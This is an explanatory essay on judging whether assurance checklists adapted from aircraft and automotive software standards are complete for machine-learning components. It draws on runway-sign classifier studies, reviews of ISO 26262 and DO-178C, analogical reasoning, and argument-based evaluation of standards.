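# Judging whether assurance checklists adapted from older standards are complete for machine learning

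## What an assurance checklist is and what completeness means

An assurance checklist is a list of things that a system's developers must show before a regulator, a customer or their own management accepts the system as safe enough to use. Many checklists for machine learning descend from older standards like the main one for aircraft software, first published in 1982. Their compilers took a document written for conventional software or hazardous industry and looked for a counterpart to each item. The resulting list looks thorough, but it may still miss ways in which machine-learning systems in particular cause harm.

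In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a prototype that recognises runway and taxiway signs from a camera on the front of the aircraft. In its least critical version, it reads the signs out to the pilot. For training and testing, they generated 500 images with a flight simulator, at four airports and in varying weather, and added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The neural network had to find at least 95 per cent of the signs, and it scored above 99 per cent on the combined test set. They then went through the eleven development and verification objectives that DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, sets for software of this low criticality. They set aside three as outside the study because a neural network changes little or nothing about them. They met the others with tests and peer reviews, and concluded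 that a team can meet all the necessary objectives.

The system is hypothetical, but suppose an airline installs it and it gives no alert at a holding-position sign because the real sign, weathered and in harsh sunlight, looks too little like the simulator's version. The team would still have met every checklist item, because none specified how many of the test images must be real. Dmitriev and colleagues observe that current certification practice does not explicitly prescribe a ratio of real to simulated test data. They call the matter important and leave it to future work.

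The supposed failure is realistic. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports accurate runway detectors trained on simulator images and a few real ones, but it treats simulated images as a reliable substitute only if developers deal with the shift from synthetic to real. The score of 99 per cent does not rule the failure out either. Real images made up a fifth of the test set, according to Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a slide presentation of the sign study. If signs were spread evenly over the images and all the misses fell on real ones, an overall miss rate of 1 per cent would mean 5 per cent on the real images.

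### Trained models and written code

In machine learning, developers make software by supplying examples instead of writing out the rules. A training algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples as well as possible. In most safety-related uses so far, the developers then freeze the weights, and the model computes outputs for new inputs.

A programmer can point to the lines of code that implement a requirement, and a reviewer can read them. Nobody can do this with a neural network's weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that the program around a network is a short sequence of simple arithmetic, and the network's behavior depends on the values of the weights. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) describe further differences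 in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. The training examples are only a subset of the inputs the system will meet in use. The model will have some error rate even when nothing has gone wrong in its development. Training again on the same data may produce a model with a quite different internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a model responds consistently to similar inputs, even though its logic comes from correlations in the data rather than from requirements that a person wrote. For the same reason, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. An assessor who examines only the program therefore sees very little of what determines that behaviour.

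Researchers disagree about how much of the older method still works for machine learning. Safety engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going from general to detailed down the left side and tests at each level going up the right. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites an argument by the safety engineer Koopman that machine learning breaks the V because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Salay and colleagues argue that only part of the V breaks. Developers can still write and check a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians", and they can specify what data to collect. The break comes where a training set replaces the detailed specification, because it may be impossible to write a full specification for a task like recognising a pedestrian. The sign classifier fits this narrower account, since its written requirements went through ordinary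 peer review without difficulty.

### Hazards, objectives and safety cases

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft rolling towards a runway in use while its crew believes the aircraft is elsewhere. ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, uses a narrower definition, under which a hazard must come from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues object that a driver who trusts automated steering too much and stops watching the road is in danger even though nothing has malfunctioned. A list based on the narrower definition would omit this hazard.

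A failure class is a group of failures that share a cause and that the same kind of check would find. If the sign reader misses signs at forty airports because all its training images came from one simulator, those misses belong to one failure class, while misses caused by a dirty lens belong to another. Completeness means covering classes rather than individual failures, because no list could name every failure.

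An assurance objective is a checklist item that states something developers must show about a system or its development. DO-178C distinguishes objectives from activities, which are the tasks developers carry out to meet the objectives. For example, the peer review that checked the sign reader's requirements was an activity for meeting the objective "High-level requirements are accurate and consistent."

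A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the US aviation regulator, divides a safety case into conclusions, the reasoning that supports them, evidence, context and assumptions. It also sensibly drops "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from the usual definition, because a case without those qualities is still a safety case. A checklist also rests on an argument, since somebody believed that a system meeting its items would be safe, but the compilers have often left that argument unwritten.

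A defeater is a specific reason why a step in a safety argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, includes a systematic search for defeaters in its method, partly because safety cases were "floundering" on autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

### The main documents

A joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European aviation standards bodies, finished DO-178C in 2011 as an update of a 1992 text. The standard sorts software into levels by the worst effect a fault could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (none), and lower levels have fewer and less strict objectives. The simplest version of the sign reader belongs at level D.

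ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of road vehicles. Under it, car makers identify hazardous events, set safety goals to address them and choose development techniques that match the risk. Researchers have studied how to adapt it to machine learning since at least 2017.

Aviation bodies are also writing objectives specifically for machine learning. EASA published the latest proposed issue of its guidance in June 2026. The industry standard, ED-324, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026 as the target date. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who expected publication in the middle of the year, report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee had not agreed on guidance for more critical levels.

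AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method's six stages and provides reusable argument patterns from which developers can build the safety case.

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks, so a technique from nuclear power and aviation now applies to general-purpose AI.

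### Relative and absolute completeness

Calling a checklist complete can mean two things. A checklist has relative completeness when each entry in a stated reference, such as another list or a model of the system, has at least one objective that addresses it. Anyone with both documents can check this entry by entry, though two readers may disagree about whether an objective addresses an entry. A checklist has absolute completeness when it covers every failure class that exists, including those nobody has thought of.

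Inspecting a checklist cannot prove that it is absolutely complete. Suppose two systems have the same checklist and are alike in everything anyone knows about them, but one also fails in a way that nobody has imagined and no item would catch. The checklist is incomplete for that system, even if it is complete for the other. An inspector who has only the checklist must give the same verdict for both, so a verdict of "complete" would be wrong for at least one. Refuting completeness is much easier, because it takes only one known failure class that no objective addresses.

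Adding a catch-all item does not help. Someone compiling a checklist could write "the developers have found and controlled every hazard", which nominally covers everything, but developers can only tick that item against the hazards they have listed. Holloway and Graydon use a very similar example to explain assumptions. An argument that all identified hazards are gone may rest on the assumption, which the argument does not support, that the developers identified all the credible ones. Hawkins and colleagues openly make this type of assumption. Their argument for a machine-learning component starts from safety requirements handed over by the wider system process and assumes that these are correct. The evidence that they are correct has to come from the safety case for the whole system.

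Relative completeness is the more modest aim, and engineers have used the idea for some time. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015), from a project with an automotive supplier, includes among its criteria for a good method that analysts can rate the relative completeness of particular steps. Such a rating is only as good as the reference behind it. According to *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022), a safety model is invalid if it lacks faults that contribute to the hazards, and a complete set of fault modes is hard to find even for one component. The paper adds that hazards also arise when no component has failed, while analysts currently use such models overwhelmingly to look for failures. If a safety model used as the reference has these gaps, a checklist that matches it perfectly will have them too.

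*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that a checklist can help to identify typical requirements for a machine-learning component, but that experts would have to review whether the items are relevant and the list is sufficient. Expert review is reasonable and probably unavoidable, but the experts would be judging the list against their own knowledge instead of a written reference.

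In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) raised a later version of the sign classifier to level C, where it may warn the crew or brake the aircraft. They wrote requirements for the image data covering airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways offset, and tagged the images accordingly. A tool then counted the images for each requirement, finding, for example, 228 for fair weather and 48 for snow. This improves on the earlier version because the count would reveal any of these conditions that had no images.

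But none of the six kinds of requirement concerned whether an image was real or simulated. The new design uses two networks, one trained on images from the FlightGear simulator and the other on images from X-Plane, with a monitor that blocks the output when they disagree. If both networks miss a real sign because it resembles neither simulator's signs, they agree, and the monitor does not block the output. The data can therefore be complete relative to the requirements without preventing the hypothetical failure.

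### Three ways an adapted list falls short

The source standard is the older document that a checklist's compiler works from. A carried-over item is an objective written as the counterpart of one in the source standard. An adapted list can go wrong in three ways.

An item carried over from an older standard may not apply to machine learning. For example, ISO 26262 has a rule against multiple use of variable names, but Salay and colleagues point out that a trained model contains nothing the rule could apply to.

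An item carried over from an older standard may technically apply to machine learning but no longer serve its purpose. For example, aircraft software teams must measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Dmitriev and colleagues, in their 2022 analysis, cite a result that a single randomly chosen input can exercise all of a neural network's code.

Machine learning may also need an item that has no counterpart in the source standard. The usual example is whether the training data are sufficient, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list among the concerns that the aviation committees found existing standards not fully equipped to address.

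Some of these shortfalls are easier to notice than others. Anyone who tries to apply the variable-name rule to a neural network will quickly see that it makes no sense. Whether it can be deleted safely depends on what the rule was meant to prevent and whether a trained model can go wrong in a comparable way. The coverage item is harder to notice because the team can carry it out, get a figure of 100 per cent and record a pass. They can see that the figure is worthless only if they know that the measurement was meant to expose gaps in the tests and code that doesn't trace to any requirement. A missing item is the hardest to notice, because even someone who works carefully through the whole source standard has no particular reason to think of it.

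A gap can also fit more than one category. The missing rule about real images in the sign study looks like an item with no ancestor, since ordinary software has no training images. But one of the eleven objectives requires that tests cover the high-level requirements, and the team met it with at least one real test image per requirement. A strict assessor might say that this objective already required more real images and had become an item in name only. Both readings are defensible, but the first calls for a new objective and the second for a stricter version of the old one.

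A long list can fail in all three ways at once. At level C, the sign classifier team analysed 23 further objectives. They reported meeting 14 directly, covering 4 by testing the model instead of the executable code, and justifying 5 by citing their two-network design. The count covers all 23 but would miss any objective that nobody wrote, and the team's plans for future work include robustness analysis and detecting inputs unlike the training data.

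## Adapting a software standard to machine learning item by item

The most direct way to build a checklist for machine learning is to go through an existing standard and ask what each item would mean for a trained model. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) does this for Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. The report uses the 2011 edition, which ISO replaced a few months after the report came out, so its list is not current guidance. It is still a good case for studying the method because it lists the items that machine learning affects, with a verdict and a reason for each.

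### The review of ISO 26262 Part 6

ISO 26262 assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, which determines how much care developers must take. Part 6 lists methods, such as design rules and types of test, and marks each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. For example, running independent versions of a component in parallel is recommended at level C and highly recommended at D, but has no recommendation at A or B. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods. In their reconstruction, all of them rest on the idea that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk of software failure to an acceptable level.

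Salay and Czarnecki restated each requirement in turn, interpreted it for machine learning and judged how far it applied. Where it fell short, they proposed an adaptation if they could. For example, the standard's methods for testing a software unit include fault injection, which means introducing faults on purpose to see how a component responds. They judged that this method applies because a tester can do something similar to a neural network by randomly altering its weights, though the technique depends on the type of model. They rejected another method from the same table, comparing a design model with the code, because it has no equivalent for a trained network.

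The authors judged other items in groups. All four mechanisms for handling errors, such as falling back to a reduced service, carried over, but none of the ten design principles for source code, such as "no recursions" and "no unconditional jumps", did. The authors noted that the purposes of these principles, such as preventing faults and making the software readable, matter just as much for a trained model. They found no accepted principles that would serve those purposes in machine learning, and they recorded this gap without filling it.

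Salay and Czarnecki rate the standard's requirement that unit tests demonstrate the specified functionality "generally applicable", but it is difficult to apply to machine learning. They infer from it that developers must carefully assess every failure on the test set, at every ASIL, and they point out that trained models normally fail on some test inputs. A very low error rate would be acceptable for hardware because nobody can eliminate random breakdowns, but programmers can fix any software error on a known input. Elsewhere they write that the safety requirements and the ASIL determine a maximum acceptable error rate, and they don't settle which rule takes precedence. A pedestrian detector that misses 100 of 10,000 test images might satisfy the rule about rates, but under the other rule its developers would still have to carefully assess all 100 failures.

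The review also covered only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, and assumed that engineers use machine learning only for single components inside a conventionally designed system. It left out end-to-end systems, in which one network converts sensor readings directly into steering commands, so none of the verdicts in the 2018 list were meant for them. In their earlier study, Salay and colleagues had advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage such systems, because retraining can rearrange their internal structure.

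### How much of the old list survives

Salay and Czarnecki traced most of the trouble to two obstacles, the lack of a complete specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained model. To estimate the damage, the authors computed a score for each obstacle:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here *a* is an ASIL, and both sums run over *M*, the set of either all the standard's verification methods or all its testing methods. C(m) is 1 if method *m* still applies despite the obstacle and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if it recommends it. A method with no recommendation adds nothing. The score is the share of recommended methods that still apply, with highly recommended ones counting double.

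A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a standard contains four methods of checking software and that nobody can interpret the implementation.

| Invented method | C(m) | R(m, A) | R(m, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test against requirements | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fault injection | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Manual reading of the code | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Manual review of the control flow | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At level A, the surviving methods contribute 2 + 1 = 3 out of 4, so the score is 0.75. At level D, they contribute 4 out of 8, so the score is 0.50. The average of the two scores is about 0.63.

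Salay and Czarnecki averaged over all four levels and obtained these scores:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly vary between levels, with standard deviations of at most 0.03. About half of each type still applies without a specification. Losing interpretability rules out three quarters of verification but almost no testing, which makes sense because a tester can feed images to a network without understanding it.

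The authors counted 83 methods, but their scores cover only verification and testing. In their table, 41 methods are in categories with those purposes. They give no score for the other 42, which are coding guidelines, design notations, design principles and ways of tolerating errors.

They also did not score the case that matters most for a neural network that detects pedestrians, where both obstacles are present at once. The published figures allow a rough estimate. A method cannot do better against two obstacles than against one, so at most 0.26 of verification survives. If a method that withstands each obstacle separately also withstands both together, at least 0.49 of testing survives, because the combined loss is at most 0.48 plus 0.03, or 0.51. The same calculation gives a lower limit of zero for verification, so a team could keep about half its testing and still lose every verification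 method on the list.

The more serious limitation is that the set *M* contains only methods the standard already had. Suppose machine learning also needs a fifth method that the invented table lacks, such as checking whether the training images resemble real roads. That method enters neither sum, so the scores stay at 0.75 and 0.50, as they would if thirty such methods were missing. Even a score of 1.00 would mean only that a machine-learning team can do everything the standard recommended to programmers.

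C(m) also does not distinguish a method that works as well as ever from one that developers can still carry out but that achieves little. With a testing score of 0.97, the authors can have excluded hardly any methods, so they presumably counted most of the standard's five measurements of test coverage as still usable. Yet in the item-by-item review they call the three that apply to single units "not directly applicable" and look to substitutes designed for neural networks.

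The earlier study by Salay and colleagues used a finer scale, sorting techniques into those that apply unchanged, those that need adapting and those that don't apply. About 40 per cent of the 34 techniques for single software units didn't apply. This result gives more information about the old items, but the percentage is again calculated only from old items.

### Where the new requirements came from

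Salay and Czarnecki did look for what the standard lacked. They amended three existing requirements and wrote twelve new ones.

The first new requirement is that before using machine learning for a safety requirement, developers must assess whether a programmed component could do the job acceptably. If it could, they must program it. For example, nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but engineers can precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and implement it with radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing. A car that only needs to avoid pedestrians can use the obstacle detector, but it needs to recognise pedestrians if it may have to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

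The old standard required a specification of every software function whose failure could be dangerous. In the amended version, developers write the strongest partial specification they can. They also specify the data for training, validation and testing, which is the second addition. A partial specification states something that must hold for all inputs without fixing every output, such as that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. Another type of partial specification is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a certain way. If F is the function that the model should compute and g is the change, then F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I. For example, the output should still be "pedestrian" if the pedestrian appears one pixel further to the right.

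The authors also amended the review of the requirements, so that it must show "adequate coverage of the input domain of the software". They want riskier inputs to be better represented in the data, so that the model makes fewer errors on them. To achieve coverage, they suggest a technique from ordinary testing, which is to divide the possible inputs into groups that should produce similar behaviour and sample from combinations of those groups. The groups depend on which characteristics somebody has thought of. The runway-sign team's six characteristics, for example, did not include whether an image was real.

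Of these additions, the data specification and the coverage rule came directly from the item-by-item review. An old item assumed a complete specification, but none was available, so the authors looked for a substitute. They say explicitly that the coverage rule compensates for accepting incomplete specifications. Adapting a list item by item is a good way to find this kind of addition, because an item whose assumption fails shows where something is missing.

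The decision gate matches no item in the old standard. It was derived from the two obstacles and from the immaturity of machine-learning engineering. Most of the other new requirements follow the stages of building a model, from collecting data and choosing a type of model to training it and explaining the test results. Some come from the research literature. For example, the rule that every feature a model uses must be causally related to its output is credited to earlier work on safety in machine learning. Under this rule, a pedestrian detector could not use average pixel brightness as a feature, even if it correlated with pedestrians in the training images.

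Salay and Czarnecki could work through the standard's text to adapt the old requirements, but their instruction for the gaps is simply to identify any additional requirements that are relevant to machine learning and correspond to no existing one. They don't specify where to look or when to stop, so the result depends on what they knew in 2018 and which of it they turned into requirements. They mention a technique for tracing misclassifications to bad training data and cite a well-known paper on images altered to fool a classifier, but none of their twelve new requirements mentions wrong labels or deliberate attacks. A generous assessor could put labels under the data specification and attacks under the old requirement to test for robustness, but a developer in a hurry might do neither.

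Salay and colleagues had also argued in the earlier study that the standard's existing recommendations for failure analysis apply to machine learning, so that part needed no search for gaps. They acknowledged that machine learning has faults of its own, for example in the training set or the learning algorithm. But they reasoned that these faults can only raise the error rate, and that the resulting failure is an incorrect output for some input, as with most software. The argument is correct at that level of description, but the description is too coarse for judging a checklist. A detector that misses pedestrians because its training images contained no snow and a program with a mistyped constant both produce incorrect outputs, but different checks would find the two problems. They therefore belong to different failure classes, and a checklist that covers one may easily omit the other.

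### When a carried-over item is a good analogy

Every carried-over item rests on an argument by analogy. An activity made conventional software safer, and machine learning resembles conventional software in some respects, so the activity should make machine learning safer too. Philosophers criticise such arguments using basic terms that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), come from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the two cases, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the original case when nobody yet knows whether they have a counterpart in the new one.

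The philosopher Mary Hesse developed this into a table with one column for each case. She required that, in the original case, the known similarities be causally connected to the feature someone hopes to carry over. She also ruled out analogies in which the new case is known to lack an essential property of the original. Paul Bartha later proposed two related tests. First, an advocate of the analogy must identify a clear connection in the original between the shared features and the result. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. For an assurance checklist, this means asking what made the old activity work and whether that still holds for machine learning.

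One item to adapt is "diverse software design," in which separate teams write different versions of a conventional software component and the system compares their outputs. Salay and Czarnecki judged the method applicable to machine learning, where developers can vary the type of model, the training data or both.

The positive analogy looks strong, because in both cases several versions do the same job and a disagreement between them exposes an error. One part of the negative analogy is that a network's behaviour comes from its training data, while a programmer works from a specification. The neutral analogy includes whether the versions tend to go wrong on different inputs, at least until somebody measures it.

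Using several versions made conventional software safer only to the extent that one team was unlikely to repeat another team's mistake. Under Bartha's tests, the analogy therefore depends on whether machine learning models also tend to make different mistakes. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of training several types of model on the same data and letting them vote on whether an image contains a pedestrian. If the data contain nobody in a wheelchair, all the models may miss a wheelchair user, and they would then vote unanimously for the wrong answer. The analogy may hold for errors that come from one model's design, but it fails for errors that come from the shared data. A better item would require developers to measure how often the models fail together on data collected separately from the training set.

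Such tests have limits, and the philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule can establish whether an analogy is good, since each one depends on particular facts about the case. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal scheme. For diverse models, the relevant fact is how often they err on the same inputs, which engineers have to measure by experiment. Hesse's causal condition may also be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and conjectured that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, and proposed an experiment. An analogy of this kind is a good reason to try an old method on a trained model, but until someone has tried it, the analogy gives only weak support for accepting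 the method as evidence of safety.

Even a perfect set of analogies would leave missing items undiscovered. The neutral analogy contains only facts about the original case, which here is conventional software. Known features that only machine learning has can go under the negative analogy, but a feature nobody has noticed appears nowhere in the table. These tests can therefore improve or remove carried-over items, but they cannot find items that have no counterpart in the original standard.

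### A gap in the definition of a hazard

ISO 26262 restricts hazards to those caused by malfunctions, a large omission that no review of Part 6 alone would have found. A driver-assistance camera might be in working order, run the software its designers intended and still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. Because nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, the analysis can exclude this danger before anyone reaches the software requirements in Part 6. Engineers could then meet every item there without addressing it.

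A separate standard, ISO 21448, fills this gap. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm from a system that works as designed. ISO published it as a full standard in 2022, but it was still in development when Salay and Czarnecki wrote. They describe it as extending the older standard to the limitations of sensors and algorithms, including machine-learning algorithms, and to foreseeable misuse. The draft suggested classes of limitations to consider when analysing hazards, as well as whole-vehicle and field tests. It did not set requirements for developing the software itself, so they thought an adapted Part 6 was still necessary.

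The omission was visible in the text of ISO 26262, where a note quoted by Salay and colleagues restricts the definition of a hazard to the standard's scope and adds that "a more general definition is potential source of harm". The standard also required engineers to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it covered some dangers that arise without a malfunction. Its scope was reasonable for the systems of the time but left a gap when cars began to depend on perception. Anyone adapting a standard should therefore examine its definitions and scope as well as its items, since a restriction there can exclude a whole class of failures.

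### Later standards for AI in cars and industry

In January 2024, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies for engineering, published TR 5469, a technical report specifically about AI and functional safety. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI systems that help develop safety functions.

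A technical report gives information without setting requirements, so the two bodies began work on a follow-up, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, the notice of the proposal from the British standards body BSI, explains that existing general standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI. It also notes that TR 5469 had examined the relationship with the software part of IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends.

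TS 22440, which is not yet finished, has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as intended for use together with the applicable functional safety standards, so the requirements will supplement the old standards rather than replace them. The committee therefore does not have to rewrite every old item, but developers will still need to know what to do with the old items that make no sense for a trained model.

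For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It runs to 172 pages and concentrates on machine learning. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in AI elements. Including insufficiencies alongside errors suggests that ISO had learned from ISO 21448. ISO's draft of August 2024 has a separate clause on data, which Salay and Czarnecki had to add to Part 6 themselves. Another clause covers how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems, so the older standard remains part of the framework.

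The new document, PAS 8800, offers no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Suppose a car maker uses an AI tool to write conventional braking software, and the tool introduces a subtle error. The finished car's brakes would contain no trained model, and an engineer would find no specific guidance on the tool in PAS 8800. TR 5469 does include AI as a development tool in its scope, so comparing the two documents would reveal the difference.

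ISO is already replacing PAS 8800. It marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two projects that would have revised it as a two-part specification. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered new projects for the first two parts of a full international standard, ISO 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain the definitions and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and describe a safety lifecycle. Further parts can then add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. In June 2026, a working group began a separate report on applying PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

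The scope of PAS 8800, published in 2024, lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, while the scope of the planned standard refers only to dangerous behaviour "due to AI errors". The new wording may just be shorthand. But if Part 1 defines an AI error as a departure from what the designers intended, the new standard will leave out the same kind of harm that ISO 26262 left out when it defined hazards as malfunctions.

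## Recovering and criticising the argument behind a checklist

Adapting a standard item by item works best when the adapter knows the purpose of each item, which standards rarely state. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, compares a standards committee's debate to building a safety case for a whole class of systems, except that nobody writes the argument down. To find out whether the checklist would still work for trained models, someone has to reconstruct that argument and look for steps that no longer hold.

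### A good record that nobody can fully explain

Rushby was writing about DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aircraft software standard. Investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error, so the standard appeared to work, but Rushby concluded that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public data on the defect rate at Level A, the standard's highest level, on differences between levels or on the effect of any single objective. Daniels cites an analysis of aircraft code in which anomaly rates did not differ significantly between Level A and Level B.

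Some of the credit may belong to factors outside the standard. Rushby points out that few companies make aircraft systems, that most of them have long experience and a culture of safety, and that aircraft makers work closely with their suppliers. Daniels also points to the role of pilots. When a unit that supplied flight data failed on a Boeing 777, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

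Rushby also made a rough estimate of the standard's own contribution, starting from this inequality:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect)

Imperfect software is software that could at some point cause a safety failure, even if it meets its written requirements. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in 10⁹ flight hours. If Level A software achieves that rate solely because of the standard, the chance that the software is imperfect must be about 10⁻⁹. But Rushby infers from several serious incidents that the real failure rate may be 10⁻⁷ or worse. Aircraft makers also test whole systems heavily, which could plausibly keep the failure rate of imperfect software below 10⁻³ regardless of the standard. The standard would then be responsible only for reducing the chance of imperfection to about 10⁻⁴.

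The two answers differ by a factor of 100,000. The calculation is only a sketch, as Rushby says, and it ignores the difference between failures per hour and failures per use. Still, it shows how much of a good safety record could come from things that no checklist item mentions.

Daniels warns that, because of this ignorance, people who want to cut costs could unknowingly remove an objective that matters. The warning also applies to anyone moving the list to a new setting. In the slides *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby advises finding out how and why certification works before changing it or extending it to other areas, such as cars. Adapting DO-178C for machine learning changes the items on the list, and often the companies, the inspectors and the people who step in when the software fails.

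### Graydon and Kelly's method

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, set out a procedure for evaluating a standard through its hidden argument. An analyst captures the argument, criticises it and then decides which criticisms point to faults in the standard.

To capture the argument, the analyst first identifies the main claim that people want to make about a system that conforms to the standard, even if the standard doesn't state that claim. The analyst then rewrites each requirement as a smaller claim supported by evidence. For example, DO-178B requires source code reviews that cover uninitialised variables. The claim is that the program never uses a variable before giving it a value, and the review results are the evidence. Next, the analyst works out what each group of requirements is meant to achieve and uses that to connect the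 smaller claims to the main one. Where the standard is vague or skips a step, the captured argument should do the same, because fixing the problem would hide it.

The analyst then takes a few related steps of the argument at a time and does eight things:

1. looks for wording that is vague or easy to misread;
2. draws out unstated assumptions;
3. judges whether each assumption is necessary and reasonable;
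4. looks for well-known fallacies;
5. looks for supposedly independent lines of reasoning that share a common part;
6. asks whether the standard omits a practice that one would expect;
7. asks whether bad experience with similar systems counts against the claim;
8. judges the strength of the argument as a whole.

An analyst could always ask for more evidence, so Graydon and Kelly adopt a rule called "as confident as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a standard should demand every useful kind of evidence unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk and the expected gain in confidence.

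Finally, the analyst checks each criticism against the standard, a stage that Graydon and Kelly call issue sentencing. For example, if a term that looked undefined in the captured argument is defined elsewhere in the standard, the analyst drops the issue.

For machine learning, the search for assumptions is probably the most productive part, since an assumption can be safe for written code and false for a trained model. Finding an item with no predecessor in the older standard depends more on the questions about omitted practices and bad experience. The analyst must look beyond the text to answer these, and the answers depend on what the analyst already knows.

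### The trial on the Common Criteria

Graydon and Kelly tried the method on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Graydon did the work alone over several weeks and found 173 issues. At the sentencing stage he discarded 52 (30 per cent), leaving 121.

| Kind of issue | Number |
|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate evidence | 60 |
| Misleading or inadequate explanation | 28 |
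| Other, mostly vague wording | 33 |

The standard's treatment of software tools is an example of missing evidence. It aims to prevent developers from using incorrect tools, but requires only that the tools be "well-defined", with clear documentation. A compiler could have an excellent manual and still produce faulty code. The standard also explains its testing requirements poorly, giving "exhaustive" testing as an aim although, according to its own notes, this is not strictly required. Its requirements for vulnerability searches are vague because they call for a "focused" search at one level and a "methodical" search at higher levels without defining either word.

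Graydon and Kelly would have called the method excellent if errors in capturing the argument had caused fewer than 10 per cent of the issues, and unworkable if they had caused more than 90 per cent. The actual figure of 30 per cent is tolerable, but these limits are so far apart that almost any result would have passed. Stronger evidence for the method is that it found problems that remained in the Common Criteria after several rounds of ordinary review.

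The trial cannot show how many problems Graydon missed, because nobody reviewed the same text by another method. Graydon and Kelly also know of no objective measure of how serious an issue is. Graydon was not a security specialist, so he could not systematically ask whether bad experience contradicted the argument.

He found some of the omissions by comparing the Common Criteria with standards from neighbouring fields. The Common Criteria, for instance, did not require developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercised, whereas DO-178B does. An analyst looking for items that only machine learning needs will often have no such standard to compare against.

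### The argument inside DO-178C

Graydon later worked with Holloway on *Explicate '78*, which reconstructs the argument in DO-178C, the current edition of the aircraft standard. They kept as close as they could to the standard's own words, speculated as little as possible, and evaluated the argument only after they had written it out.

For Level D, the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This rests mainly on two claims, that the software's high-level requirements faithfully develop the requirements the aircraft's designers gave it, and that the finished code faithfully develops those high-level requirements. If both hold, the code does what the designers asked for.

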